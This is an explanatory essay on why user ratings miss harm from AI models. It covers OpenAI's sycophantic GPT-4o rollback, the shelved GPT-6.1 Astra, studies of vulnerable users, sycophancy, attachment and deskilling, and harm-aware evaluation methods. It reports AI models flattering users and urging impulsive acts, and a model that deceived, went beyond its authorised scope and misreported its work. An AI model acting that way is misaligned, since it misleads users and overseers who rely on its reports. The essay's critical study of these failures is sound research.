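OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how good ratings led the company to release a harmful update to GPT-4o. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its written rules, and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users.

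The new signal was a reasonable idea because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes to the model's memory of past conversations may also have contributed.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, which can happen even when the combination is bad. Suppose an honest answer starts 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.4. The honest answer stays ahead after any one or two of the changes but falls 0.2 behind after all three.

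OpenAI's pre-launch tests gave mostly good results. The model did well on question sets that test its abilities and behaviour, and people seemed to like it in a small A/B test that measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested questions about suicide and health. No launch test measured sycophancy, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

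OpenAI chose the metrics over the testers' impressions and finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

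OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and poor reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it cannot measure them precisely and even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider trials with volunteers before some releases.

This account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible, which called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison with the thumbs signal removed, so how much that signal contributed is uncertain. The failure of the launch process is better established, since OpenAI had little to gain from admitting that it overruled its own testers because of good user ratings.

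### Release decisions since then

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers an October 2025 update to ChatGPT, introduces tests concerning mental health and unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot. LLM judges check whether the answers break the company's policies. These tests can catch harm that a thumbs-up misses, since a user may enjoy an answer that encourages dependence. But the judges grade only the text, so the tests can't show whether anyone became dependent.

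In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a new set of alignment tests and reports that the model stayed within its authorised tasks better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on both. OpenAI also saw what it considered high levels of deception, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t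 Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

OpenAI went ahead with a launch in April 2025 when it had good ratings and a vague warning from its testers. In September 2026, it did not launch GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly on two specific tests. This looks like progress, but the public reports don't include Astra's user ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI put the test results ahead of good ratings. The tests also covered how the model carries out tasks, which is a different problem from flattering or misleading advice.

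The test of how a model reports its work matters for every other rating, because users often judge several hours of an assistant's work on a computer by the summary at the end. If the summary is false, the user is rating a job that didn't happen as described, like the rater with the incomplete log.

### How far the comparison with recommenders goes

The basic problem with both recommenders and assistants is that developers score them by people's reactions and then train them to get better reactions. Lang and colleagues note that recommender users, like assistant users, give feedback without seeing the information the system left out. Users can't click on a video the app didn't show them, and few will rate an answer lower because it omits a warning they have never heard of. When developers judge a chatbot by how much people use it, as in *CharacterFlywheel*, the problems with watch time and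 return visits apply almost unchanged.

But a recommender can only choose from what other people have made, so it can't show a customer the claim that the $1,010 television has 8K unless a seller has made it. An assistant can make up that claim for a customer who asks for 8K. In the clickbait model, creators had to work out what the ranking rewarded and change their videos. Training directly changes an assistant's answers to fit what is rewarded, and in the study by Liang and colleagues this took only one or two days.

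Developers also have more control when their system writes the content. A video platform can move a misleading clip down the feed but can't correct it, while an assistant's developers can train it to add the missing warning. They can also generate a second answer to the same request within seconds and ask which one would leave the user better off. This comparison defines harm, and it is much harder to make between versions of a feed.

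The other big difference is that raters can follow written instructions. A click only records what somebody did, but a company can ask a paid rater or an LLM judge to prefer the answer that admits uncertainty, even if the other is more pleasant to read. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, for example, uses a language model to judge answers against a list of written principles. Recommender companies can also pay assessors to apply such rules, but only to a small sample of what people watch.

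Written principles work well for qualities a rater can check by reading the answer, such as flattery, as long as someone does check. OpenAI's rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025. A principle adds little for facts outside the answer unless the rater can look them up. The rating form in the shopping simulation reserved a 5 for clear, accurate and highly helpful information, but the chatbot that misled most of its customers still got mostly 5s.

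## Harm that depends on who the user is and how long they use an assistant

An AI company could argue that helpfulness ratings don't need to register harm because it runs separate safety tests. It can rule out every version of its assistant that fails a safety test, then launch the remaining version with the best ratings. This is a sensible division of work, and if the safety tests caught every harmful answer, it wouldn't matter that the ratings missed them.

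The division fails when both kinds of test miss a harm. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) describes what safety tests usually cover. Some check whether a model will help with dangerous requests, such as planning a cyberattack or making a chemical weapon. Others check how it tends to behave, for example whether it deceives or flatters people. Companies have also added tests for crises, such as OpenAI's tests of conversations about suicide. Most of these tests look for answers that would be wrong for anybody.

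Much ordinary advice is right for only some people. A safety tester has no reason to object to a sensible weight-loss plan, and a rater will probably find it helpful, but it could be dangerous for someone recovering from anorexia. Kempermann and colleagues use the term "user welfare safety" for how safe advice is for the particular person who acts on it. Their test questions include whether to pay off debt or invest, whether to move a parent into assisted living, and how to tell if one's drinking has become a problem.

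### The same answer for different users

Kempermann and colleagues tested three assistants on 48 health and money questions based on Reddit posts. Professionals in the two fields invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each client's profile had 14 facts, such as income, debts, health and family situation. The questions contained none of these facts, so the assistants answered without knowing who was asking.

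An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, then graded the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, based on how likely the advice was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be, and whether the answer included adequate safeguards. It graded the answers once without a profile and again for particular clients.

| Subject and assistant | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
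| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

For highly vulnerable clients, safety scores fell by about two points, from "safe" (5) to "somewhat unsafe" (3). One of these clients was a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. The question was how to lose weight without gyms or expensive diet plans. The answer suggested weighing oneself once or twice a week, measuring one's waist every two weeks, and eating less if the numbers didn't change, and it mentioned disordered eating only in its last line. This advice is ordinary for most readers, but weighing and measuring can trigger a relapse in someone with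 this history.

Another case is less convincing. A delivery driver earns $18,000 a year, owes $3,500 on credit cards and asks what to do with a small inheritance. The assistant's answer was to put the money in a savings account while deciding. Kempermann and colleagues object that the debt costs over 20% a year in interest while savings earn about 4%. On $3,500, that difference is about $47 a month. But the answer also included advice to pay off any debt that charges more than 7 or 8%, so a reader who followed all of it would lose little.

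Nobody checked the judge's scores against those of human experts, which Kempermann and colleagues acknowledge as a fundamental limitation. They find the similar results across assistants and subjects somewhat reassuring, but the same judge produced them all. Its instructions also allowed it to take a point off for highly vulnerable users and add a point for users with strong resources. If it took off the full point every time, the remaining drop would be only 0.8 to 1.2 points, and the higher scores for low-vulnerability clients could come entirely from the added point.

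A low score also doesn't by itself mean the answer did harm, because almost any financial decision is riskier for someone with no savings, whatever an assistant tells them. But the assistant could have answered the weight-loss question more safely by putting the warning about eating disorders first. The warning would take other readers a few seconds to read and might stop the 17-year-old from reading on.

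### What users leave out

Real users often say something about themselves when they ask for advice, so Kempermann and colleagues repeated the test with one, three or five facts from the profile added to each question. They added the facts either in the order professionals ranked them by importance for safe advice, or in the order regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention them.

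With five extra facts, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4. The average gap between the judge's scores with and without the profile shrank from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 in finance, but was still 1.3–1.4 points in health. The finance result is weak evidence of hidden danger because the instruction about vulnerable users could account for all of the remaining gap. The health gap is slightly too large for the instruction to account for all of it.

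The order of the facts made no significant difference, because users and professionals chose mostly the same ones. On health questions, the two rankings shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts. However, the users were saying what they would disclose, and people may behave differently when they type a real question. Someone hiding an eating disorder from their family may not mention it to a chatbot either. An assistant can do well on medical exam questions, which state the relevant facts, and still give bad advice to a patient who leaves one out.

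It may also be unclear which facts an assistant should ask for. The professionals agreed closely on what matters for advice about debt (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on what matters for advice about drinking, gambling and similar habits (0.15).

### Whether people follow the advice

Advice can harm or help people only if it affects what they do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied this with 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o. A comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

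People followed advice about serious matters nearly as readily as advice about trivial ones. Even when an LLM judge rated the stakes as high, over 60% said they had acted on the advice. But people don't always do what an assistant tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

The advice was mostly safe. Luettgau and colleagues trained a filter on professionals' ratings to catch harmful messages before participants saw them. After manual review, they judged that 0.09% of messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have received at least one. At that rate, if a million people had the same kind of conversation with an unfiltered model, nearly 10,000 would receive such a message. The filter could miss dangers that depended on facts the participant hadn't mentioned.

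Following the advice didn't make people better off than talking about hobbies. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight after the conversation, perhaps because they had just been thinking about it, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported better well-being than those who didn't, but this was equally true of people who followed advice about hobbies. The difference is therefore probably due more to the kind of people who follow advice than to the advice itself.

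There was one small benefit when GPT-4o had access to participants' answers to questions about themselves. With access, 77.7% of participants followed its advice, compared with 73.6% without it, and their well-being at the follow-up was slightly higher. This fits the finding that assistants give safer answers when they know more about the user, but it also means that such an assistant has more influence when it is wrong.

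Luettgau and colleagues also looked for serious harm to individuals. Around 6–8% of participants in each group got markedly worse on short questionnaires about depression or anxiety, whatever topic they had discussed. Without the hobby group for comparison, a critic could easily have blamed the advice for these cases. But the study could have missed a moderate increase. If its nine groups were equally large, personal advice would have had to raise the share from 7% to about 12% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

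In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts also ranked AI advice above the top-voted Reddit replies, both overall and on effectiveness and warmth. This is good evidence about how the advice reads, but the experts didn't see what happened to anyone who took it.

### Approval and the willingness to apologise

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often assistants take the user's side in a conflict with someone else. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was to blame, choosing only posts where readers had blamed the writer. On average, 11 models approved of what the writer had done in 51% of these cases.

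They then ran three experiments on how this approval affects people. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an approving or disapproving chatbot. The table shows how much approval changed participants' answers on seven-point scales.

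| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rating of the answer's quality | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how human the style was | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

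In all three experiments, the approving replies got higher ratings and made people less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. A developer who compared the two kinds of reply by quality ratings or return visits would choose the approving kind, which makes reconciliation less likely. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its effect on them.

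These results come from comparing an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, without a neutral reply as a baseline. The approving chatbot may have made people stubborn, or the disapproving one may have persuaded them to apologise. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because readers often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who had been in the wrong, and a user who did nothing wrong could be worse off after a chatbot talks them into an apology.

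*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a second model call to remove approving language from the neutral replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than a conversation with the neutral one. The earlier experiments measured different outcomes, so these results don't contradict them, but they suggest that some of the effect on willingness to apologise came from the disapproving replies.

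### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Most of them had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the rest used no chatbot for the study. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because approval is most likely to harm users in those situations.

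Users rated the sycophantic version as more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. But by the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The researchers think the chatbot made friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. Users of the sycophantic version felt almost as understood by it as by the people in their lives.

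The other results are less alarming. The sycophantic version didn't reduce the time people spent with others, how understood they felt by others, or their willingness to admit they might be wrong, and it didn't affect their emotional well-being. Satisfaction did drop, but it was a secondary outcome that the researchers had listed as exploratory. Among the four main outcomes, the clear effect was that users became more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot, relative to friends and family. Whether that harms them depends on the advice they would have got from each.

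In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A company could therefore offer users a choice of styles and still have most of them pick the flattering one.

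### Attachment, loneliness and mood

Warmth can affect users even when an assistant doesn't flatter them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of the open model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions were designed to build a relationship with the user by joking, claiming to have feelings and showing personal interest, while others were formal and distant. The researchers created these versions by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern of numbers, at different strengths, in the model's internal calculations.

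| Outcome | Warm versions compared with distant ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was (0–100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0–100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant |

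Helpfulness ratings did not differ detectably between the warm and distant versions, although users' attachment did. Engagement and likeability ratings also differed, and were higher for the versions that produced more attachment. Both appeal and attachment were highest for moderately warm versions. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little less warm than this and that models were getting warmer, so developers who follow users' ratings may increase attachment without intending to.

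Attachment isn't necessarily harmful, and the study found no effect of warmth on users' mental health. The estimate for emotional health was fairly precise, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way. An average effect as large as the 0.06 standard deviations that people gained from leaving Facebook is therefore unlikely, though the two studies measured different things. Users felt slightly happier right after talking to the warm versions, but this benefit shrank over the month.

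Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of dependence in individuals by checking whether each user's liking for the model and sadness at leaving it rose or fell over time. For 23% of users, liking fell while sadness rose, which the researchers treat as a warning sign. About 25% would show this pattern by chance if both trends were random and unrelated, so the figure is not strong evidence on its own. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version of the model instead of a distant one, about one more showed the pattern.

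Talking about feelings didn't help either. After a month, people who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who had discussed government policy, but they were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the model only once. The policy discussions may have done some good, in which case the emotional ones lacked that benefit but did no harm. This difference matters for judging the assistant, because discussing policy isn't a realistic alternative for someone who wants to talk about a divorce.

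*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant effect of voice or conversation type on loneliness or emotional dependence in a week-by-week analysis. People who used the chatbot for longer each day became slightly lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to longer use rather than resulted from it.

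*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for how long they used ChatGPT. This adjustment can mislead if voice changes how long people use it. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones, so a single score for "emotional harm" would hide that the two effects went in opposite directions.

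There is also evidence that chatbots can help lonely people. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), which reviews research on the long-term effects of assistants, cites studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness, and others in which practising a difficult conversation with an AI made people more confident when they had it with a person. The benefits seem clearest when people use an assistant alongside other support. A company that made every assistant cold and formal to prevent dependence might deprive these users of these benefits.

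### Learning with help and working without it

A student who gets an assistant to solve a homework problem will probably rate the answer highly, because it is correct and saves an hour. The rating doesn't measure whether the student could solve the next problem alone. Denton and colleagues cite studies in which AI help gave people a false sense of competence while weakening their understanding. They also describe a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose at first but whose expertise gradually declined.

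Suppose a student solves six out of ten practice problems alone and then gets 70% in an exam. With an assistant, the same student would solve nine out of ten but get only 55% in the exam, because the student did less of the thinking during practice. Both the practice results and the student's ratings would favour the assistant. To detect the loss, a tester would have to test the student without the assistant.

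The loss matters less if the student will always have an assistant. Few people are worse off because calculators weakened their long division. But Denton and colleagues argue that people need expertise to ask an assistant the right questions and to notice when it is wrong. This argument is strong for a doctor, whose patients depend on somebody catching the errors, but weaker for somebody who wants a letter translated once and doesn't plan to learn the language.

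AI help can also improve learning. Denton and colleagues note that computer tutors built before today's language models have raised students' results, and that there are early signs that newer assistants can too if their designers guide how students use them. A good tutor might give a hint and have the student finish the problem. Some students would rate that as less helpful than a full answer, even if they learned more from it.

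### Why short-term ratings miss slow effects

Denton and colleagues use the term "alignment myopia" for training assistants on immediate reactions without enough attention to later effects. Companies collect most ratings within a single conversation, but people use assistants for months. The benefits of an answer, such as saved time or comfort, usually come at once, so they affect the rating. Harms such as lost skills or weaker friendships build up over many conversations, and no single answer does enough damage for a user to rate it lower.

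This problem is harder to correct than the one in the simulated shopping study, where showing raters the outcome of a purchase was enough to fix their ratings. A shopper can trace a missing feature to one false claim, but someone who has become less patient with friends after 200 conversations with an assistant can't tell which conversation was responsible.

A simple example shows how misleading an early test can be. Suppose each daily conversation gives a user 1 unit of benefit but makes every later day worse by 0.02 units. After n days, the total benefit is

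n − 0.01 × n × (n − 1)

After seven days the total is 6.58 units, only 6% less than it would be without lasting damage. After day 51, each further day lowers the total, and by day 101 the user has lost everything they gained. If the damage from each conversation instead wears off after a week, the total after seven days is the same, but the user then gains 0.86 units a day indefinitely. So even a seven-day test that measures well-being perfectly can't distinguish an assistant that eventually harms people from one that keeps helping them.

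The trials so far don't settle which of these patterns is more accurate. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, users shifted early towards asking the chatbot for advice and continued to do so. In the four-week study by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations grew, but mostly in the last week, when users were about to lose access. Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens after a year.

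Experiments support some of the harms that Denton and colleagues list, but others are researchers' warnings about what might happen, for example that people will stop recalling shared events together if they can ask a chatbot. Long-term outcomes are also hard to trace to an assistant, because users' jobs, families and health change at the same time. A company that trains its assistant for long-term well-being also has to decide what is good for people who may disagree. Denton and colleagues acknowledge this danger of paternalism and don't want developers to ignore what users prefer now.

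Short tests can also miss slow benefits. In the first session of the study by Kirk and colleagues, users found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points, because users had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the distant ones. If both trends continued at the same rate, the distant versions would overtake the warm ones after about 31 sessions, or just over six weeks of weekday use, but a team that tested for only one week would have discarded them by then.

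## Ways to put harm into an evaluation and their limits

Developers have four main ways to make an evaluation account for harm. They can ask users what they want on reflection, report a harm score beside the relevance score, test a chatbot on simulated vulnerable users, or run a long experiment and measure how the participants are doing at the end.

| Approach | Data that goes in | Number that comes out | Harms it misses |
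|---|---|---|---|
| Asking users on reflection | Considered choices, requests and regrets | How closely the output matches what users say they want | Dangers users don't know about, and harmful things they calmly want |
| Harm score beside relevance, with a limit | Harm labels for items or answers | Two scores, and a pass or fail | Harms that nobody labelled, or that build up across items |
| Simulated users | Conversations between a chatbot and a model playing a user | How often or how badly the chatbot misbehaves | Whatever happens after the conversation, and users unlike the simulated ones |
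| Long experiments | Surveys or records of people given different versions | The average difference in an outcome | Rare harms, and harms to people who drop out |

### Asking users what they want on reflection

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first scrolled through eight real Facebook posts for a minute, reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from reliable sources, but they hadn't reacted more to posts from reliable sources than to posts from unreliable ones. The researchers had deliberately left out people who showed no such gap, so we can't infer from the study how common it is.

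In interviews, each participant then ranked posts for an invented person, such as an undecided 18-year-old, and compared the result with a ranking of the same posts by total engagement. The participants' feeds put more reliable sources at the top and resembled the engagement ranking even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Participants were mostly more satisfied with their own feeds, but this result is weak, since people tend to like what they have made. They may also choose worthier news for an invented teenager than for themselves.

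Four of the 20 participants produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking like a company. The other two wanted trustworthy posts but couldn't tell which sources were trustworthy. Reflection doesn't give people knowledge they lack, so someone who wants cleaning tips will still want them after careful thought, and may still pick the page that recommends mixing vinegar into bleach.

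Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, show how a platform could use people's stated wishes. A user types a request, such as "Never recommend me war movies", and a model predicts how well each item fits it. The platform then adds this prediction to its usual ranking score:

new score = usual score + weight × fit with the request

In a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, this made people more satisfied and helped them feel more in control, without reducing engagement. But the result in a real app would depend on the weight, and Carroll and colleagues note that platforms typically choose such weights through A/B tests. If a team judges those tests by engagement, it will follow users' requests only to the extent that engagement doesn't fall. Letting users set the weight would avoid this.

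Asking people what they want may also do more to add good content than to remove bad. *Compass* (2026) reports that a tool prompting people to reflect while they scroll raised the share of posts they wanted more of from 20% to 49%. The tool made no significant difference to the share they wanted to avoid, which matters more for preventing harm. Detailed questioning can backfire too. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), feeds built from interviews drew more strong preferences, both for and against, than a standard feed did.

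Asking users simple questions about regret costs less. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.20 between regret and the length of a social media session, but 0.48 between regret and how far people felt they had exceeded their intended time. This supports asking people how long they meant to stay. But the same people reported both the regret and the excess time, so a bad mood could have raised both.

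### Reporting harm beside relevance

The simulation by Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues of film recommendations for people at risk of suicide reports relevance and harm as separate numbers. Their method, RankAid, takes the relevance that an ordinary recommender predicts and adjusts it:

adjusted score = max(0, relevance − α × v × risk + β × v × comfort)

Here v is the user's vulnerability, from 0 for a stable person to 1 for someone in an extreme crisis. A language model read each film's title, synopsis and tags, and rated the film's risk and its power to comfort from 0 to 1. The researchers set α and β, the weights on these ratings, to 0.2 each.

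For example, the model gave the thriller *Copycat* a risk of 0.70 and a comfort of 0.30, and gave *Toy Story* 0.05 and 0.85. Suppose a user's predicted relevance is 0.90 for *Copycat* and 0.70 for *Toy Story*. *Copycat* still ranks higher when v is 0.5, by 0.86 to 0.78, but *Toy Story* ranks higher when v is 1, by 0.86 to 0.82.

| User's vulnerability | NDCG | Harmful share of top ten | Comforting share of top ten |
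|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.220 | 9.2% | 53.2% |
| 0.56 | 0.162 | 0% | 93.8% |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0% | 97.0% |

At the highest vulnerability, RankAid lowers NDCG by 32%. A team would reject it on NDCG alone, but could decide whether the protection was worth that loss if it also saw the harm figure. The table also suggests that RankAid could give the same protection while lowering NDCG less. No harmful films remain once vulnerability reaches 0.56, and beyond that point RankAid gives up more NDCG just to add comforting films.

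The evidence that this would protect anyone is weak. No one at risk of suicide took part, and the ratings came from ordinary film fans, so the drop in NDCG reflects people's usual tastes, which may differ from what they would want in a crisis. The researchers also used the same labels to rerank the films and to count the harmful ones, so the harmful share was almost certain to fall. Those labels class 18% of the films as harmful, but the simulation did not test whether watching them makes anyone worse.

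A team with two scores still needs a rule for choosing what to release. It could set a limit on harm and launch the most relevant version that stays below it. OpenAI's promise to block launches over deception, even when A/B tests look good, is such a rule. Under this kind of rule, no gain in relevance can make up for exceeding the limit. But harm below the limit doesn't affect the choice, so a version just under it can beat a much safer one by being slightly more relevant. The team could reduce this problem by preferring the less harmful of two versions with similar relevance.

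A limit on harmful answers also requires a large enough test. Suppose the limit is 2 per 1,000 and a version actually gives 3. That version has a 42% chance of passing if the team checks 1,000 answers and a 3.5% chance if the team checks 10,000.

### Choosing a price for harm

Many teams would rather have one number than two. Signed NDCG and compatibility both produce one by subtracting harm from benefit, and any such score needs a price for harm. Here are invented figures for three versions of an assistant, with

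combined score = useful answers − price × harmful answers

| Version | Useful answers per 1,000 | Harmful answers per 1,000 | Score at a price of 10 | Score at a price of 50 | Score at a price of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 3 | **770** | 650 | 200 |
| B | 740 | 1 | 730 | **690** | 540 |
| C, which often refuses | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 | **600** |

The weight of a harmful answer is the number of useful answers it cancels out. Version A scores best if the weight is below 30, B if it is between 30 and 140, and C if it is above 140. More testing can't settle which version is best, because these figures are already exact. People who disagree about the weight may choose different versions. Setting a limit on harmful answers requires the same judgment, since a limit of 2 per 1,000 selects B, just as a weight of 50 does.

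MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes tests of ten AI models on more than 800 behaviours, each classed as beneficial or harmful. When the researchers changed the weight of each group of tests, the broad groupings of models stayed the same, but some models with neighbouring ranks swapped places. MIT Media Lab therefore reports beneficial and harmful behaviour separately and doesn't name a best model. Even a simple pass rate involves a choice of weights. If every behaviour counts equally, calling a user by a pet name lowers a model's score as much as mishandling a crisis.

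The product team usually sets the weight given to harm by default. If it tunes that weight through A/B tests, it will probably settle on one that protects engagement. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues would let administrators adjust α and β to follow clinical guidelines. Clinicians are well placed to judge how serious a harm is, but they have no special insight into how much people would mind losing 60 useful answers.

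Who should decide how much a harm counts probably depends on the harm. Users can set the weight themselves for harms they understand, such as staying up too late. For severe harms that users can't easily judge, a regulator could set one limit for every company, so that careful companies don't lose customers to careless ones. Whoever decides, the company can publish the weights at which the winner changes. Someone who learns that A wins only below a weight of 30 can then judge whether that weight is reasonable.

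### Testing chatbots on simulated users

Harm can build up over several replies that each look supportive. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues tested for this in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) by having a language model play vulnerable users. They combined five conditions, such as depression and mania, with six aims, such as getting help with a risky plan, to make 30 types of user. Each type talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for up to ten turns. A second model scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

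Concern rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. It was lower for a simulated healthy user with the same six aims. The chatbots' supportiveness seems to have been part of the problem. Encouragement may help someone who lacks confidence, but it can make things worse for someone in a manic state who is about to spend their savings. A rater who saw only one reply could easily miss this.

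The model playing the user also had instructions to draw out a failure, so the scores don't estimate how often real users would get bad replies. The scores can also depend on which models run the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.02, when Anthropic's models played the user and the judge, and scored 1.90 when OpenAI's GPT-5 played both. The next best chatbot had scored 3.02, so Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that favouritism between models from the same company doesn't explain Claude's lead. But they report the GPT-5 retest only for Claude, and the other chatbots' scores might have changed too.

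ImpactBench covers more than mental health. Its simulated users are teenagers and adults who pursue a hidden goal over several turns, for example getting a chatbot to write a whole essay for them. The ten models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. They performed worst on learning because they often did students' thinking for them.

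Simulated users differ from real ones in ways that matter for safety. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, a role normally given to language models. The models were more cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start, and tended not to push back when the chatbot made a mistake. As a result, the chatbot succeeded more often with simulated customers. On an index of similarity to real users, where 100 is a perfect match, separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers.

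A chatbot can protect a user more easily if the user explains the problem clearly. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues told simulated users how openly to talk about suicidal thoughts. Only 36.5% of clinicians' ratings of the conversations matched the intended level of openness. Most mismatches were one level too high or too low, so the test may not reliably cover people who only hint at what they are planning. Giving the judge a profile of the user would help it grade the replies but wouldn't make the simulated user more realistic.

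### Checking the judges against experts

These tests rely on LLM judges, so researchers compare the judges with human experts. Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of 90 conversations on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk and whether it guided the user to human care. *TherapyGym* (2026) used a standard rating scale for therapists' skills. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

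| Test | Experts with each other | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk (Bentley and colleagues) | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Vulnerable users (Weilnhammer and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| ImpactBench (MIT Media Lab) | 0.12 to 0.54, depending on the behaviour | 0.67 |
| Therapy skills (*TherapyGym*) | 0.59, from an earlier study of the scale | 0.56 |

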